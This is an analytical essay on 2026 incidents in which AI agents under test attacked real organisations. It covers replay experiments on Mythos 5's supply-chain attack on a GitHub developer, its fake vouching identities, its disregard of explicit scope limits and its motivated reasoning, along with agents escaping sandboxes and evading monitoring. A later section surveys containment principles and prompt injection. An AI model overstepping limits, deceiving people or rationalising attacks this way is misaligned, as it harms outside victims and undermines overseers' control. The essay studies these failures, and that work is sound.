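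This time the agent got into the server. OpenAI later told the agency that its model had made the server "carry out instructions sent through the public reporting interface," without an account or password. The agent read parts of the portal's internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file. OpenAI's review found no evidence that it had reached patient records, personal information or credentials, or that it had kept any access.

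OpenAI's security team had documented the break-in by August 12, after a review of past agent activity, but OpenAI didn't tell Services Australia until September 10, 83 days after the break-in. It emailed the warning to an address for tips from the public, where the agency's staff found it the following afternoon. The prime minister's office learned of the break-in nine days after the email arrived.

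In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologized for both the unauthorized access and its response. *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (Pearlman, 2026) reports that Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, attended a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney on October 6 and said that the company had introduced new measures to prevent a repeat.

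The Medicare case is more troubling than its modest harm suggests, because the agent had been given a research question, whereas Claude and Gemini had been told to break into something and chose the wrong target. Xinhua's *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026) reports that OpenAI said the model was for internal use only and lacked the safeguards of its public products. The missing safeguards might explain why nothing blocked the attack, but not why the agent attempted it.

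Higgins thought an instruction would have fixed the problem, but the agent's failure at the health institute makes this less certain. When one public body wouldn't give it non-public data, the agent tried another.

Much less is public about the American sites. Mills reports "attempts" by OpenAI's agents to hack US government websites but does not describe a break-in. Desai's statement that the agents hacked government sites is well supported for Australia but less so for the United States. Mills also reports that OpenAI's agents leaked 53 images from ChatGPT users online, which harmed OpenAI's own customers rather than an outside organization.

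### The cases side by side

The table compares the cases on the same points. "No barrier" means the agent could reach the outside system through an open connection, whether or not the testers intended it.

| Agent | Meant to be online? | Limits in its instructions | Were they enforced? | Did it show that it knew the target was real? | Who noticed, and when | Known harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
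| Claude Opus 4.6 (early version) | No | Not disclosed, beyond a statement that it was in a simulation | No barrier | No, it thought the test authorized its actions | Anthropic, months later | Settings altered, personal information read |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | No | Addresses for the simulated target, but no limit on where to look | No barrier | Yes, and it continued | Anthropic, July 24 | Credentials taken, several hundred rows of data exposed |
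| Claude Mythos 5 | No | No limit on where to look | No barrier | It considered this, then dismissed it | Anthropic, July 24 | Malware on 15 systems, one company's credentials stolen |
| Claude research model | No | No limit on where to look | No barrier | Yes, and it then stopped | Anthropic, July 24 | One company's application compromised |
| Gemini | No | Addresses for the simulated target; the rest not disclosed | No barrier | Yes, and it then stopped, according to Google | Not disclosed; developers told in late July | Three companies' systems entered; no damage, according to Google |
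| OpenAI model in Irregular's test | No | Addresses for the simulated target; the rest not disclosed | No barrier | No, according to OpenAI | Irregular, by July 29 | One website exploited, its credentials used |
| Meta model | No | Not disclosed | No barrier | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | An outside service exploited |
| OpenAI agent, Medicare portal | Apparently yes | Not disclosed | The portal's own controls failed | Not disclosed | OpenAI, by August 12 | Internal files read, test file created |
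| OpenAI agents, US government sites | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |

As far as anyone has disclosed, none of the victims in these cases raised the alarm. The first two organizations Anthropic managed to reach hadn't noticed Claude. Hugging Face, which detected its intruder, seems to have been the exception.

Opus 4.7, the research model and the agent at the Medicare portal all looked elsewhere after failing to reach what they were supposed to reach. The attack on Hugging Face similarly followed unsolvable problems.

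### Tens of thousands of incidents

The individual cases are a tiny part of the tens of thousands Mills reported in September. Her sources' examples include bypassing guardrails, creating message boards, escaping sandboxes, hijacking websites, self-prompting and trying to avoid monitoring. The total may therefore count an agent that prompts itself the same as one that hijacks a website.

The sources compared the severity of the incidents with what OpenAI had disclosed in the preceding days. Most of the incidents aren't known to have caused real-world harm, but this is less reassuring than it sounds because OpenAI took up to 54 days to document the Medicare break-in, and Anthropic's first search missed a case in which Claude had read people's personal information.

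Without the number of runs, the total can't be turned into a rate. Suppose "tens of thousands" means 50,000. If the companies did 500,000 runs, one in ten went wrong, which would be terrible. If the right comparison is with the 481 million transcripts that Anthropic searched, the rate is about 1 in 10,000. OpenAI's review covered "billions" of training and evaluation runs, according to Information Age, and 5 billion runs would make the rate 1 in 100,000.

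It's also unclear what the sources counted as one incident. Anthropic counted six runs as three incidents because four of the runs hit the same company. The 1,200 or so agents on the message board in the Hugging Face case could count as one incident or 1,200. If each agent counted separately, a few episodes of that size would account for a good part of the total.

Incident rates also depend on what is counted. Anthropic found four break-ins in 481 million transcripts, a far lower rate than the 1.5% of runs in which Opus 5.5 tried to escape its sandbox. The first figure counts successful intrusions into real organizations, and the second counts attempts in a test designed to elicit them.

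Mills writes that the number of incidents shows the problem to be "orders of magnitude more complex" than the public knows. There were many more incidents than the public knew about, but that doesn't necessarily make the problem more complex. Thousands of incidents could have a handful of causes, much as one badly chosen company name led to disclosures by several developers. The figure is better evidence of how much work the investigators have and how little of this behavior anyone was catching at the time.

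### Missing limits and false descriptions

Desai's WarGames problem fits the three Claude break-ins from July fairly well. Anthropic, which wrote the prompt, hadn't limited where Claude could look for the flag. It now thinks Claude probably wouldn't have gone online at all if the prompt had clearly explained which systems were in scope. That explanation is very close to Desai's diagnosis.

The scenario in which the simulated target shared its name with a real domain is a slightly weaker example of a missing limit. Irregular says it gave the models the target's internal addresses and never told them to attack the real domain. Providing those addresses did not rule out other targets, so Desai could still say the limit was missing, but most models kept to the addresses they were given.

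Anthropic also told Claude something false in these tests, which Desai's account leaves out. "You have no internet access" is a description of the environment rather than a rule, and it implies that anything the model can reach must be part of the exercise. It is therefore hardly surprising if a model told this treats a real system as part of the exercise.

An instruction to attack only systems in the exercise wouldn't necessarily have stopped Claude from attacking a real company, since it believed that the company was in the exercise. A list of permitted addresses would have been safer, because checking an address against a list doesn't require the model to know whether it's in a simulation. So the advice to specify limits is sound here, but the kind of limit matters a great deal.

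The false description can't fully excuse Opus 4.7, which continued after recognizing that the company was real. It had no explicit rule for that situation, so its case is one of missing limits. The research model had no such rule either, but it stopped. Because the models behaved differently without a rule, a developer who relied on either one to supply the missing limit would have been taking a risk.

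The break-ins in Irregular's tests aren't good examples of a set limit failing. The testers meant some of the environments to be offline, but according to Anthropic, Claude went through an open path, so it had no barrier to defeat. The Medicare portal is a better example, although Services Australia set the limit. The agency let the public request statistics but not run commands on its server, and the AI agent got past that restriction. OpenAI hasn't published the instructions that would show whether it had also set a limit that the agent disregarded.

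Anthropic's January case is hard to classify for the same reason, since all that is known about the instructions is that they described a simulation. Google's statement leaves out most of what Gemini was told. The Meta case and the attempts on US government sites can't be classified at all. Neither can the great majority of the tens of thousands of incidents, for which the only public description is the list of types that Mills's sources gave.

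## Whether agents obey limits they have been given

Anthropic thinks Claude would probably have stayed offline if its prompt had explained which systems were in scope, and Higgins made a similar guess about OpenAI's agents. Researchers can test such guesses by returning an agent to the moment before it did something harmful, adding a limit or a relevant fact, changing nothing else, and counting how often it repeats the action. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, did this after one of its own tests went wrong in July 2026. Anthropic ran separate experiments on the same events.

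### The test that went wrong

According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute had seven models attack two simulated networks in capture-the-flag exercises to compare the networks. AISI gave the agents open internet access so they could download tools, and it switched off the usual filters on hacking requests.

In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took unauthorized action against real people and organizations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Claude Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

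In the most serious run, Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack, which means hiding malicious code in software that the victim is likely to install. After permitted methods failed, it concluded that a machine in the exercise was downloading software from GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and picked a project there whose developer had nothing to do with the test. It proposed a change that would have added malware to the project. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) recounts that an outsider examined the code safely and warned the developer, and that Mythos 5 responded by inventing another person to vouch for it. The developer refused the change. Mythos 5 was still pressing for approval when it reached the limit on how much text it could produce.

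One agent also left public messages on GitHub offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind. AISI's security team noticed disguised traffic leaving the test on July 28 and stopped all the runs within an hour. It has found no evidence of real-world harm.

AISI hadn't told the agents to stay off the open internet or avoid manipulating people. According to AISI, it hadn't been clear that models trained to behave well needed such instructions. So far, the case matches Desai's WarGames problem almost exactly.

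In some of the runs, the prompts mistakenly put a network off limits even though the intended solution went through it, so those runs tested whether the model would obey a stated limit. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 tried the forbidden route in 7 of the 10 runs where it had these flawed instructions. Ten runs is a small sample, and attacking that network was less serious than attacking a stranger. Still, the limit was explicit, and the model usually disregarded it when it conflicted with the goal. An obedient agent would have reported that it couldn't solve the task as set.

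AISI says that agents sometimes took unauthorized action even when they had the instructions needed to solve the challenge properly, so the impossible task doesn't explain every case.

### Replaying the attack

An agent that works for hours produces more text than its model can process at once. When the text gets too long, the model summarizes its work and continues from the summary. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) used such a summary to restart the attack on the developer.

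The researchers chose the point at which Mythos 5 was about to submit its malicious code. By then it had posted a fake bug report with hidden instructions for the developer's AI assistant. The researchers first replaced misleading words in the summary, such as "personas" for the people Mythos 5 was targeting. They then added as many as 16 clarifications, including that the model was on the live public internet, that the attack would have consequences for real people, and that the developer wasn't an authorized target.

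A second AI system made up realistic responses to Mythos 5's commands, so nothing reached the real internet. The researchers ran 25 replays with no clarifications, 25 with two, and so on, up to 25 with 16. They counted a replay as an attack if the model attacked the developer, tried to, or prepared to.

Mythos 5 attacked in all 25 replays even with all 16 clarifications in the summary. The researchers then added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK," which also told the model to undo what it had already done to the developer, and it attacked in 3 of 25 replays.

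Anthropic also ran replays of the same incident. According to Bot Mutiny, some started before the attack and others midway through it or later. In some of the early replays, Anthropic edited the model's reasoning to include the thought that its actions might harm real people. The table combines both sets of results.

| Replays by | Starting point | What the researchers added | Mythos 5 began or continued the attack |
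|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | During the attack | 16 clarifications | 100% |
| AISI | During the attack | 16 clarifications and an order not to attack | 12% |
| Anthropic | Before the attack | Nothing | 83% |
| Anthropic | Before the attack | A thought about harming real people | 13% |
| Anthropic | Middle of the attack or later | Nothing | 98% |
| Anthropic | Middle of the attack or later | Signs that the developers were real | 95% |

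The two teams agree that facts about the victim made little difference once the attack was under way, which Anthropic suggests was due to a kind of "momentum." The same concern had far more effect before the attack began, but Anthropic had inserted it directly into the model's reasoning, which an ordinary customer can't do. A developer could try to train a model to consider it without being prompted.

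AISI's direct order was also very effective, which is good evidence for Higgins's view that an instruction would have helped. But it wasn't reliable, and with only 25 replays, the true rate of disobedience could plausibly be from about 3% to 31%.

The experiment may exaggerate the disobedience, because the order appeared in the model's notes. As Järviniemi and colleagues point out, limits usually come in instructions from the developer or user. The notes also still contained a ranked plan for continuing the attack, which contradicted the order. On the other hand, the order had the advantage of identifying the victim, which real instructions seldom do. The researchers could include this detail only because they already knew whom Mythos 5 would attack, and nobody writing the original prompt would have thought to mention a stranger's small software project.

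A tester who writes limits in advance has to make them more general, such as a list of the systems the agent may attack. Anthropic tried similar limits when it investigated Claude's earlier break-ins, using simulated tests that included a challenge whose only solution lay outside the stated scope. In Anthropic's replication of the capture-the-flag exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time.

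### What Mythos 5 said when asked

With more clarifications in the summary, Mythos 5 more often recognized that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope, but it attacked just as often. The AISI researchers tested its understanding to check whether it attacked because it had misunderstood the clarifications. They stopped at the same point and asked it directly whether the attack would harm a real person and whether it was out of scope. With about four clarifications, it already answered yes more often than not.

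Claude Opus 4.8, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, also frequently attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that the attack would harm real people. This result depends partly on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the developer was real, they found a clear gap between answers and actions in just three models: Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5. Opus 5.5 was the only model in the main comparison that never continued the attack.

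A developer therefore can't establish that an agent will respect a limit by asking it to explain the limit. A direct question about harm makes the model focus on harm, but in the middle of a long task, most of the text concerns passwords, error messages and what to try next. In many of the replays in which a model attacked, it never mentioned harm. Explicit reasoning about harm appeared in 11–57% of those replays, depending on the model.

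When Mythos 5 did discuss whether the developer was real, it often argued badly. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of justification they considered clearly invalid. The most common, which appeared in 90% of responses, was that the project contained a file of instructions for Claude, so the exercise's designers must have planted it as bait. But many human programmers keep such a file because they use Claude to write code. Mythos 5 also argued that the developer couldn't be a stranger because a proper exercise would never make anyone attack a stranger. This argument is circular because it assumes the attack was part of the exercise.

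Every invalid justification the researchers observed supported the conclusion that the developer was simulated. Mythos 5 also reached this conclusion more often the longer it continued the attack, and new evidence doesn't explain the increase. The researchers had another model review the results of Mythos 5's commands. It rated the results as evidence against any link between the developer and the exercise in 18 of 25 replays, and as evidence for a link in only one.

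The researchers call this "motivated reasoning" because Mythos 5 seemed to favor whichever conclusion let it finish the task, and they suspect it had no other motive.

Anthropic had come to a similar view in September of the run in which Mythos 5 published malware on PyPI. It now thinks its July report relied too heavily on what Claude said it believed. When Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the results of individual commands without the earlier context, the copies were much more likely to read those results as signs of a real system. Making it clearer that the system was real didn't meaningfully change what the model did unless the proof was unambiguous, in which case it stopped.

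The internal research model stopped its attack in the real incident but continued it in most of Anthropic's replays, which makes its behavior less reassuring. Opus 4.7, which had assumed that the test authorized its attack, attacked significantly less often when Anthropic added clues that the attack was unauthorized. The same kind of information can therefore restrain one model and have little effect on another from the same company.

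Archer and Suhendra's idea that language models are "plot extenders" offers a less psychological explanation. A model that has written many pages about a staged exercise is likely to write another. This would account for the momentum, and for the better judgment of copies that hadn't seen the earlier pages. It is a weaker explanation for why Mythos 5 produced more bad justifications than less capable Claude models given the same summary.

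Either explanation is a problem for limits that require interpretation. To obey "attack only authorized systems," an agent has to decide which systems are authorized. If its reasoning is biased towards conclusions that let it continue, it can break the rule while writing that it is complying. An order to leave a particular developer alone requires much less interpretation, which may be why it worked so much better than the clarifications.

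### Instructions as text

In the example of the traveler with a $300 prepaid card, the card issuer's computer compares every price with the balance, and no argument about how good the ticket is can affect the result.

A language model has no equivalent step for the instruction "spend no more than $300." The instruction enters the model as text, along with the rest of the prompt, the web pages the agent has opened and everything it has written. The model uses all of this text to calculate a probability for each possible next piece of text. The instruction usually makes a command to buy a $900 ticket much less likely, but other text can make it more likely again.

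In AISI's test, the standing instructions included "Don't give up if your first approach doesn't work." That is sensible advice for a puzzle, but Mythos 5 had to weigh it against a conflicting instruction to stay within certain networks. In a replay that included the order not to attack, it reasoned about the contradictions in its notes, then attacked anyway.

Even a small chance of disobedience adds up over a long task. If an agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance of breaking an instruction at each decision, and the decisions are independent, it has a 63% chance of breaking the instruction at least once over 1,000 decisions. In practice the decisions aren't independent. An agent that obeys at first may well continue to obey, but the momentum in Anthropic's replays suggests that a single lapse can also lead to many more. Claude's earlier break-ins happened during runs of roughly 10 to 34 hours of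 active work, which left a lot of time for a first lapse.

Training determines how much weight a model gives to instructions. Developers can reward a model for following instructions, but they also reward it for finishing tasks. For example, a model might be able to finish a training task only by breaking a rule in its instructions. It might stop in 80 of 100 attempts and score nothing, but in the other 20 write that the rule doesn't apply because the system is simulated, break the rule and get full marks. Training would then make everything it did in those 20 attempts more likely, including writing the excuse, even if it never intended to deceive anyone.

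Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that something like this happened to Mythos 5, but they call their evidence relatively indirect because they didn't have access to its training data. Anthropic, which did, found biased reasoning in transcripts from reinforcement learning. If training had been directly rewarding this reasoning, it should have become more common as training went on, but it didn't. Anthropic found no single root cause.

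It did find that adding more training exercises aimed at good behavior reduced biased reasoning in a separate test. So a company can influence how its models treat limits, even if it can't say exactly where the problem came from.

### Newer models and tests they recognize

Järviniemi and colleagues also built 100 simulated hacking challenges to find out whether the attack was a fluke. In each one, the instructions named an in-scope target, and the model began with a summary of its earlier failed attempts. The researchers measured how often each of eight models then tried to deliver malicious code to somebody outside the exercise, and recorded the main reasons models gave for not doing so.

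| Model | Developer | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason given for holding back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
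| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Models can score zero for different reasons. Opus 5.5 mostly cited scope or harm when it held back, while GPT-5.5 mostly wrote that the attack wouldn't work, so a more capable model that reasoned the same way might have gone ahead. The figure for Opus 4.8 may be too low, because the model ran out of room for text in 153 of its 200 runs.

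Anthropic's later models did far better than Mythos 5. OpenAI's models got worse, from 0% for GPT-5.5 to 7% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 32% for GPT-6 Astra. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) had reported the same trend in September. So newer models aren't automatically more obedient, and greater skill at hacking can make disobedience more common.

The improvement in Anthropic's models is also smaller in some other tests. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 almost never attacked in AISI's 100 scenarios, but they took severely harmful actions about 30% of the time in Anthropic's September replication. In Anthropic's October replays of the attack on the GitHub developer, Mythos 5.1, Opus 5.5 and an internal research model began the attack 0–13% of the time. These rates apply to particular situations and don't measure how often a model will disobey in general.

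Another difficulty is that the newer Claude models often suspected they were being tested, and a model that recognizes a test of its obedience may obey for that reason. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of a test in only 2% of runs on AISI's challenges, but the later Claude models did so much more often.

As an invented example, suppose one model never suspects a test and attacks in 2% of runs. Another suspects a test in 95% of runs and never attacks in those runs, but attacks in 40% of the rest. Both have a measured attack rate of 2%. In ordinary use, where neither model has reason to suspect a test, the first would still attack 2% of the time and the second 40%.

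Researchers could try to tell them apart by looking only at runs where the model didn't mention a test. But out of 300 runs, that would leave just 15 for the second model, and models don't always write down what affects their behavior.

Suspicion can also make a model look worse than it is. A model that thinks the whole internet is fake may attack because it expects no harm, and in a simulation that expectation is correct. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that the results of its commands were fabricated, so its 32% result is hard to interpret. Järviniemi and colleagues note that its attacks still went beyond its instructions. They also think that claiming to be in a simulation shouldn't excuse a model's bad behavior in a test, because models sometimes make the same claim during real work. OpenAI found such claims in 0.76% of the internal traffic it examined.

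Anthropic thinks better training may account for some of the progress. AISI says it can't tell how much comes from training and how much from models recognizing the test. Anthropic's experiment with extra training exercises gives its explanation some support, but it measured biased reasoning, and training can reduce biased reasoning without reducing attacks by as much.

When Anthropic assessed Mythos 5 for release, it judged the model's behavior roughly comparable to that of Opus 4.8, but in AISI's later scenarios Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code more than seven times as often as Opus 4.8 did. Anthropic says its tests had never included a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution. It has now added such tests but expects that other gaps remain.

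### How much of this Desai can accept

Desai could accept nearly all of these results. The essay says that people must specify what software is allowed to do, but not that a sentence in a prompt is the best way to do so. A limit stated in words is weaker than one enforced in code. According to AISI's incident report, none of the agents tried to break out of the sandbox separating them from AISI's other systems. The software developer Simon Willison was surprised that AISI had used no network restrictions. Given that and the disabled filters, he found it "entirely unsurprising" that agents attacked real targets.

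The results also support Desai's claim that the companies weren't helpless, because they show that a company can change how often its agents disobey. A direct order prevented the attack in 22 of 25 replays. Anthropic's later models also behaved better, probably at least partly because of its training.

The experiments weaken a simpler version of the essay's argument, that agents cause trouble because nobody has told them what to avoid. Mythos 5 attacked in situations where it could correctly explain that the attack was harmful and out of scope, and sometimes after an explicit order to stop. Specifying a limit reduces the danger, but the company also needs to know how often its agent will ignore the limit, and tests can't yet measure that reliably.

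In response, AISI (2026) now says that test environments must prevent harm whether or not models behave as expected. Bot Mutiny reports, citing Anthropic, that the institute has committed to running these tests without internet access until it has stronger controls.

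## What interfaces, permissions and isolation can hold

AISI's new policy relies entirely on containment, which is also where Desai's fourth premise looks most plausible. Computer scientists may not know how to make a model obey, but they were designing barriers around untrustworthy programs decades before chatbots. Desai and Riedl make the technical case in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (final version 2026), arguing that the interfaces between programs already limit an agent's ability to go rogue and that a model's training adds another layer of protection.

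### One booking, step by step

Early in the article, a user asks an agent to plan and book two weeks in Bora Bora. The agent can't write a ticket directly into an airline's records, because programs run separately and don't share memory. It has to send a request through an API, or application programming interface, which specifies what one program will accept from another and what it will return. The agent can only use APIs it has information about, so the agent's developer normally describes each one in the system prompt. In the article's example of a weather service, the description tells the model to provide a city and to choose Celsius or Fahrenheit.

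Suppose the agent has found a seat for $900. An airline might handle the booking request in five steps:

1. Identity: The request includes a key, a string of characters that the airline issued to a registered customer. If the key is missing or invalid, the airline's program refuses the request.
2. Permission: The program looks up what that account may do. This one may search for flights and book them, but it may not set fares or open other customers' bookings.
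3. Validation: The program compares the details with its own records. It rejects a date that doesn't exist, or an offer of $9 for the $900 seat.
4. Rate limit: The program counts the account's recent requests. If the agent has sent a thousand in the last minute, it has to wait.
5. Execution or refusal: The airline's program asks the bank for payment through another API. If the bank approves, the airline issues the ticket. Otherwise the agent gets an error message.

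As with the traveler's prepaid card, no argument the agent produces can change the result.

Desai and Riedl illustrate the last step with a historian, Marla, who asks an agent to buy any book on an obscure theory and forgets to set a maximum price. Two sellers' pricing programs have driven each other's prices up, and the cheapest copy costs $24 million. The agent tries to buy it, but the card company declines the charge because it exceeds Marla's credit limit. For smaller mistakes, Marla could ask her bank to alert her to large purchases and could dispute a charge afterwards. If a company's agents cause too many returns, sellers may also refuse to deal with those agents.

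The example is easy because the book's price is absurd. A $4,000 copy would have cleared a $5,000 credit limit, and Marla might have been nearly as upset. The card company sets its limit to make sure it gets its money back, so the limit protects Marla only where her interests and the company's coincide. Likewise, the airline's checks mostly protect the airline. If Marla wants a limit that suits her, she or the agent's developer has to set it.

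An agent can sometimes do harm with a request that passes every check. In a case the article cites, a security researcher at Meta found that her agent had deleted emails, ignoring her instructions about archiving them. An email service can't distinguish a deletion the owner wants from an unwanted one if both come from her agent with her key. But it could offer a key that allows archiving and not deletion.

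### Trained values as a second layer

Interfaces help less when a harmful action looks like ordinary use of a service, such as posting a lie on social media. For these cases, Desai and Riedl rely on value alignment, or training a model so that its outputs and actions fit human values. The usual minimum is that a model should be helpful, honest and harmless. They call this training "a strong, under-recognized barrier to rogue AI Agents."

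They apply both layers to a scenario from the law professor Jonathan Zittrain, in which a student asks an agent for help with a boring class and the agent phones in a bomb threat. A well-trained model is unlikely to propose this unless the user has worked hard to get around its training. Even then, the agent needs a service that makes phone calls, and the common ones require an account, which links the call to a customer. The service also has good reasons to block bomb threats.

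One layer can also make up for another's failure. OpenAI designed its Operator agent to ask before taking any significant or irreversible action, but according to the article, the agent bought a newspaper reporter a dozen eggs for $31.43 without asking. The credit card company notified the reporter, who could have canceled or disputed the purchase.

This is a reasonable defense against a malicious user of somebody else's well-trained agent, which is the threat Desai and Riedl mostly have in mind. The latest date in their footnotes is July 14, 2026, a week before OpenAI admitted to the attack on Hugging Face, so they couldn't have considered what followed. In that summer's incidents, no user was trying to cause harm. The developers had removed filters and monitoring, but much of the models' safety training was still in place when the agents attacked.

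Part of the explanation may be that the three values conflict. Riedl and Desai wrote in 2025 that helpfulness shouldn't take priority over harmlessness. A model that has learned to persist at a task until it succeeds may have learned nearly the opposite.

### What computer scientists had worked out by 1988

Desai could cite a long tradition of work on containment. Much of it began when the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share a computer. Until then the Air Force had mostly protected its machines by keeping outsiders away. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, pointed out that this did not stop a malicious user who already had access and could write and run programs. An AI agent in a sandbox is in much the same position as that user.

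Anderson's panel recommended a "reference monitor", which checks a list of what a program may do whenever that program tries to use a file, a device or another program. The monitor must be impossible to tamper with, impossible to bypass, and small enough to analyze and test completely. If it meets all three requirements, a program can't reach anything the list forbids.

The report then tested a real system against these requirements. On one Honeywell computer, the hardware kept each user's program inside its own area of memory, but it suspended this check whenever the operating system acted on a user's behalf, so programs could get around the check. The operating system could have served as the monitor instead, but it had 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, far too many to verify completely. People hired to break in had also succeeded several times. Anderson thought similar criticism applied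 to every system on the market.

The guarantee also has limits that matter for AI agents. It assumes that the system always identifies its users correctly, that the hardware works, and that somebody has secured the building and the communication lines. And the monitor enforces whatever is on the list, including permissions that nobody should have granted.

Anderson also distinguished between systems that let users submit only certain queries and systems that let them write programs. The technology of the time could make the limited system reasonably secure if its builders were trustworthy, but it couldn't secure a system that allowed general programming. The distinction still matters, because an agent that can only call an airline's booking API is like the user with a fixed set of queries, while an agent with a command line is like the programmer. Desai and Riedl's online shopping examples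 mostly involve the first kind of agent, whereas the agents that attacked Hugging Face could write and run programs.

Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, considered a different danger, that a program may leak the data it is given. A customer might give confidential figures to a tax program that somebody else wrote. Even if the program can't open any of the customer's other files, it may pass the figures to its author. Lampson wanted to confine the program so that it could send information only to the customer.

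That is very difficult. The program could write the figures to a file for its author to collect later, or encode them in the bill. It could also alternate between heavy calculation and heavy disk use, so that another program on the same machine could read the figures from the changes in speed. Lampson called such routes covert channels because nobody had intended them to carry information.

A covert channel may be slow but still leak a short secret. At one bit per second, a program using eight bits per character could leak a 20-character password in under three minutes. Leaking a one-terabyte file, a plausible size for a large AI model, would take about 250,000 years. Lampson suggested limiting a channel's capacity as an easier alternative to closing it, and a limit of one bit per second could protect the model but not the password.

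Forbidding a program to call any other program confines it safely, but Lampson considered this rule "quite impractical." The alternative is to let it call only programs that are either trusted or confined themselves. Somebody then has to find every channel through which the trusted programs could leak information, and Lampson doubted there would ever be a rigorous way to do this in even a moderately complex system.

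OpenAI's shared software store illustrates the difficulty, because the sandboxes' isolation depended on the store being trustworthy. The agents left one another notes in it, much as Lampson's tax program might leave a file for its author. They also took administrator control of the store, which showed that it failed Anderson's requirement about tampering as well.

By 1975 computer scientists had also formulated the principle of least privilege: a program should have only the access its job requires. This limits the damage from a break-in, though it doesn't prevent one. If a travel agent's key can only book flights, a thief who copies the key can't read its owner's email. To apply the principle, somebody has to know in advance what access the job requires. That's easy enough for booking a flight, but much harder for an open-ended request such as "find out why our sales fell."

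Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) describes an accident about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. Customers used its compiler, a program that translates code into a form a computer can run. Tymshare let the compiler write to any file in the compiler's directory so that it could record statistics. Customers could also name a file to receive notes about errors in their code. One customer entered the name of Tymshare's billing file, which was in that directory. The customer didn't have permission to change the file, but the compiler did, and it overwrote the billing records.

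The compiler had permissions from both Tymshare and the customer, and no way to specify which ones it was using. Hardy's solution was to replace file names with "capabilities," each of which both identifies a file and grants permission to use it. The customer would have had to give the compiler a capability for the billing file, and didn't have one. Capabilities prevent a program from using its own authority by mistake when it acts for somebody else, but the program can still misuse a capability it is supposed to have. An ordinary API key is less secure than Hardy's capabilities because anyone who copies the string can use it.

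AI agents easily become confused deputies. An agent that handles email has its owner's permissions, but it also reads messages from strangers, which may contain instructions. Rescorla (2026), in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, gives the example of an email that, when an agent tries to summarize its owner's messages, causes the agent to send them to an attacker. The compiler in the original confused deputy example kept the file name separate from its own instructions, whereas a language model receives both instructions and data as text.

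All this gives considerable support to Desai's phrase "long understood," at least for the principles. Lampson wrote in 1973 that people knew "well enough" for practical purposes how to run an untrustworthy program safely if the only concern was unauthorized access. But Anderson had just described protection against a malicious user on a shared computer as "neither hopeless nor solved," and no commercial system provided it. They could both be right, since researchers can know how to design a secure system long before anyone sells one. Rescorla writes that nobody knows how to secure AI agents completely. Current best practice is to assume that the model will misbehave and to limit the damage it can do.

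### Requests that get around the checks

Desai and Riedl assume that an agent's request comes through the intended interface, with the agent's own credentials. Each of the airline's checks depends on an assumption like this.

| Check | What the airline assumes | How the assumption can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Only the customer has the key | Somebody else finds or steals it |
| Permission | The account's permissions suit the task | The owner granted more than the task needs |
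| Validation | The program rejects every improper request | A flaw in the program lets one through |
| Rate limit | One account means one customer | Many accounts share the work |
| Payment | A bad purchase will exceed the credit limit | It costs less than that |

Agents in 2026 got past the identity check by using other people's credentials, some stolen and some found in public files. When an agent presents a working key, the check works as designed and treats the agent as the key's owner. Anderson had explicitly excluded this problem from the reference monitor's guarantee.

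They got past validation by exploiting flaws. In Hardy's terms, the server behind the Australian Medicare portal was a confused deputy, because it used its own authority over its files on behalf of a visitor who had none. An airline's booking program could have the same weakness. The five steps describe how the program should handle requests, but a flaw lets a request make it do something else.

The evidence on accounts is more favorable to Desai and Riedl, who expect registration to make misuse traceable and payment to make it harder still. When Mythos 5 set out to publish its malicious package, registering for a free email account didn't stop it, but having to pay for a phone number did.

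Desai and Riedl partly anticipate these problems in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*. They concede that an agent with access to a computer's terminal can run any command a person could, so it can get around barriers that rely on it not knowing about other APIs. But they argue that it would still have to get past requirements such as authentication. They add that companies already defend against spam, networks of hijacked computers and other automated attacks, most of which a competent programmer can carry out without an AI agent.

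Those defenses did help, since Hugging Face locked the intruders out within days. But the reply about authentication was that agents would find it hard to get past, and several got past it. The case for APIs is therefore much stronger for agents that send requests the normal way than for agents that look for flaws and stray passwords.

### Careless builders or stronger agents

People disagreed about whether the summer's failures were ordinary mistakes or the beginning of something harder to fix. Axios' *Humans are leaving the door wide open for AI hacking*, published on August 4, took the first view. Experts told Axios that the incidents resulted from preventable weaknesses in human-built test environments. Aviv Nahum, who runs Above Security, called them "preventable security mistakes" and not "autonomous rebellion," a view close to Desai's.

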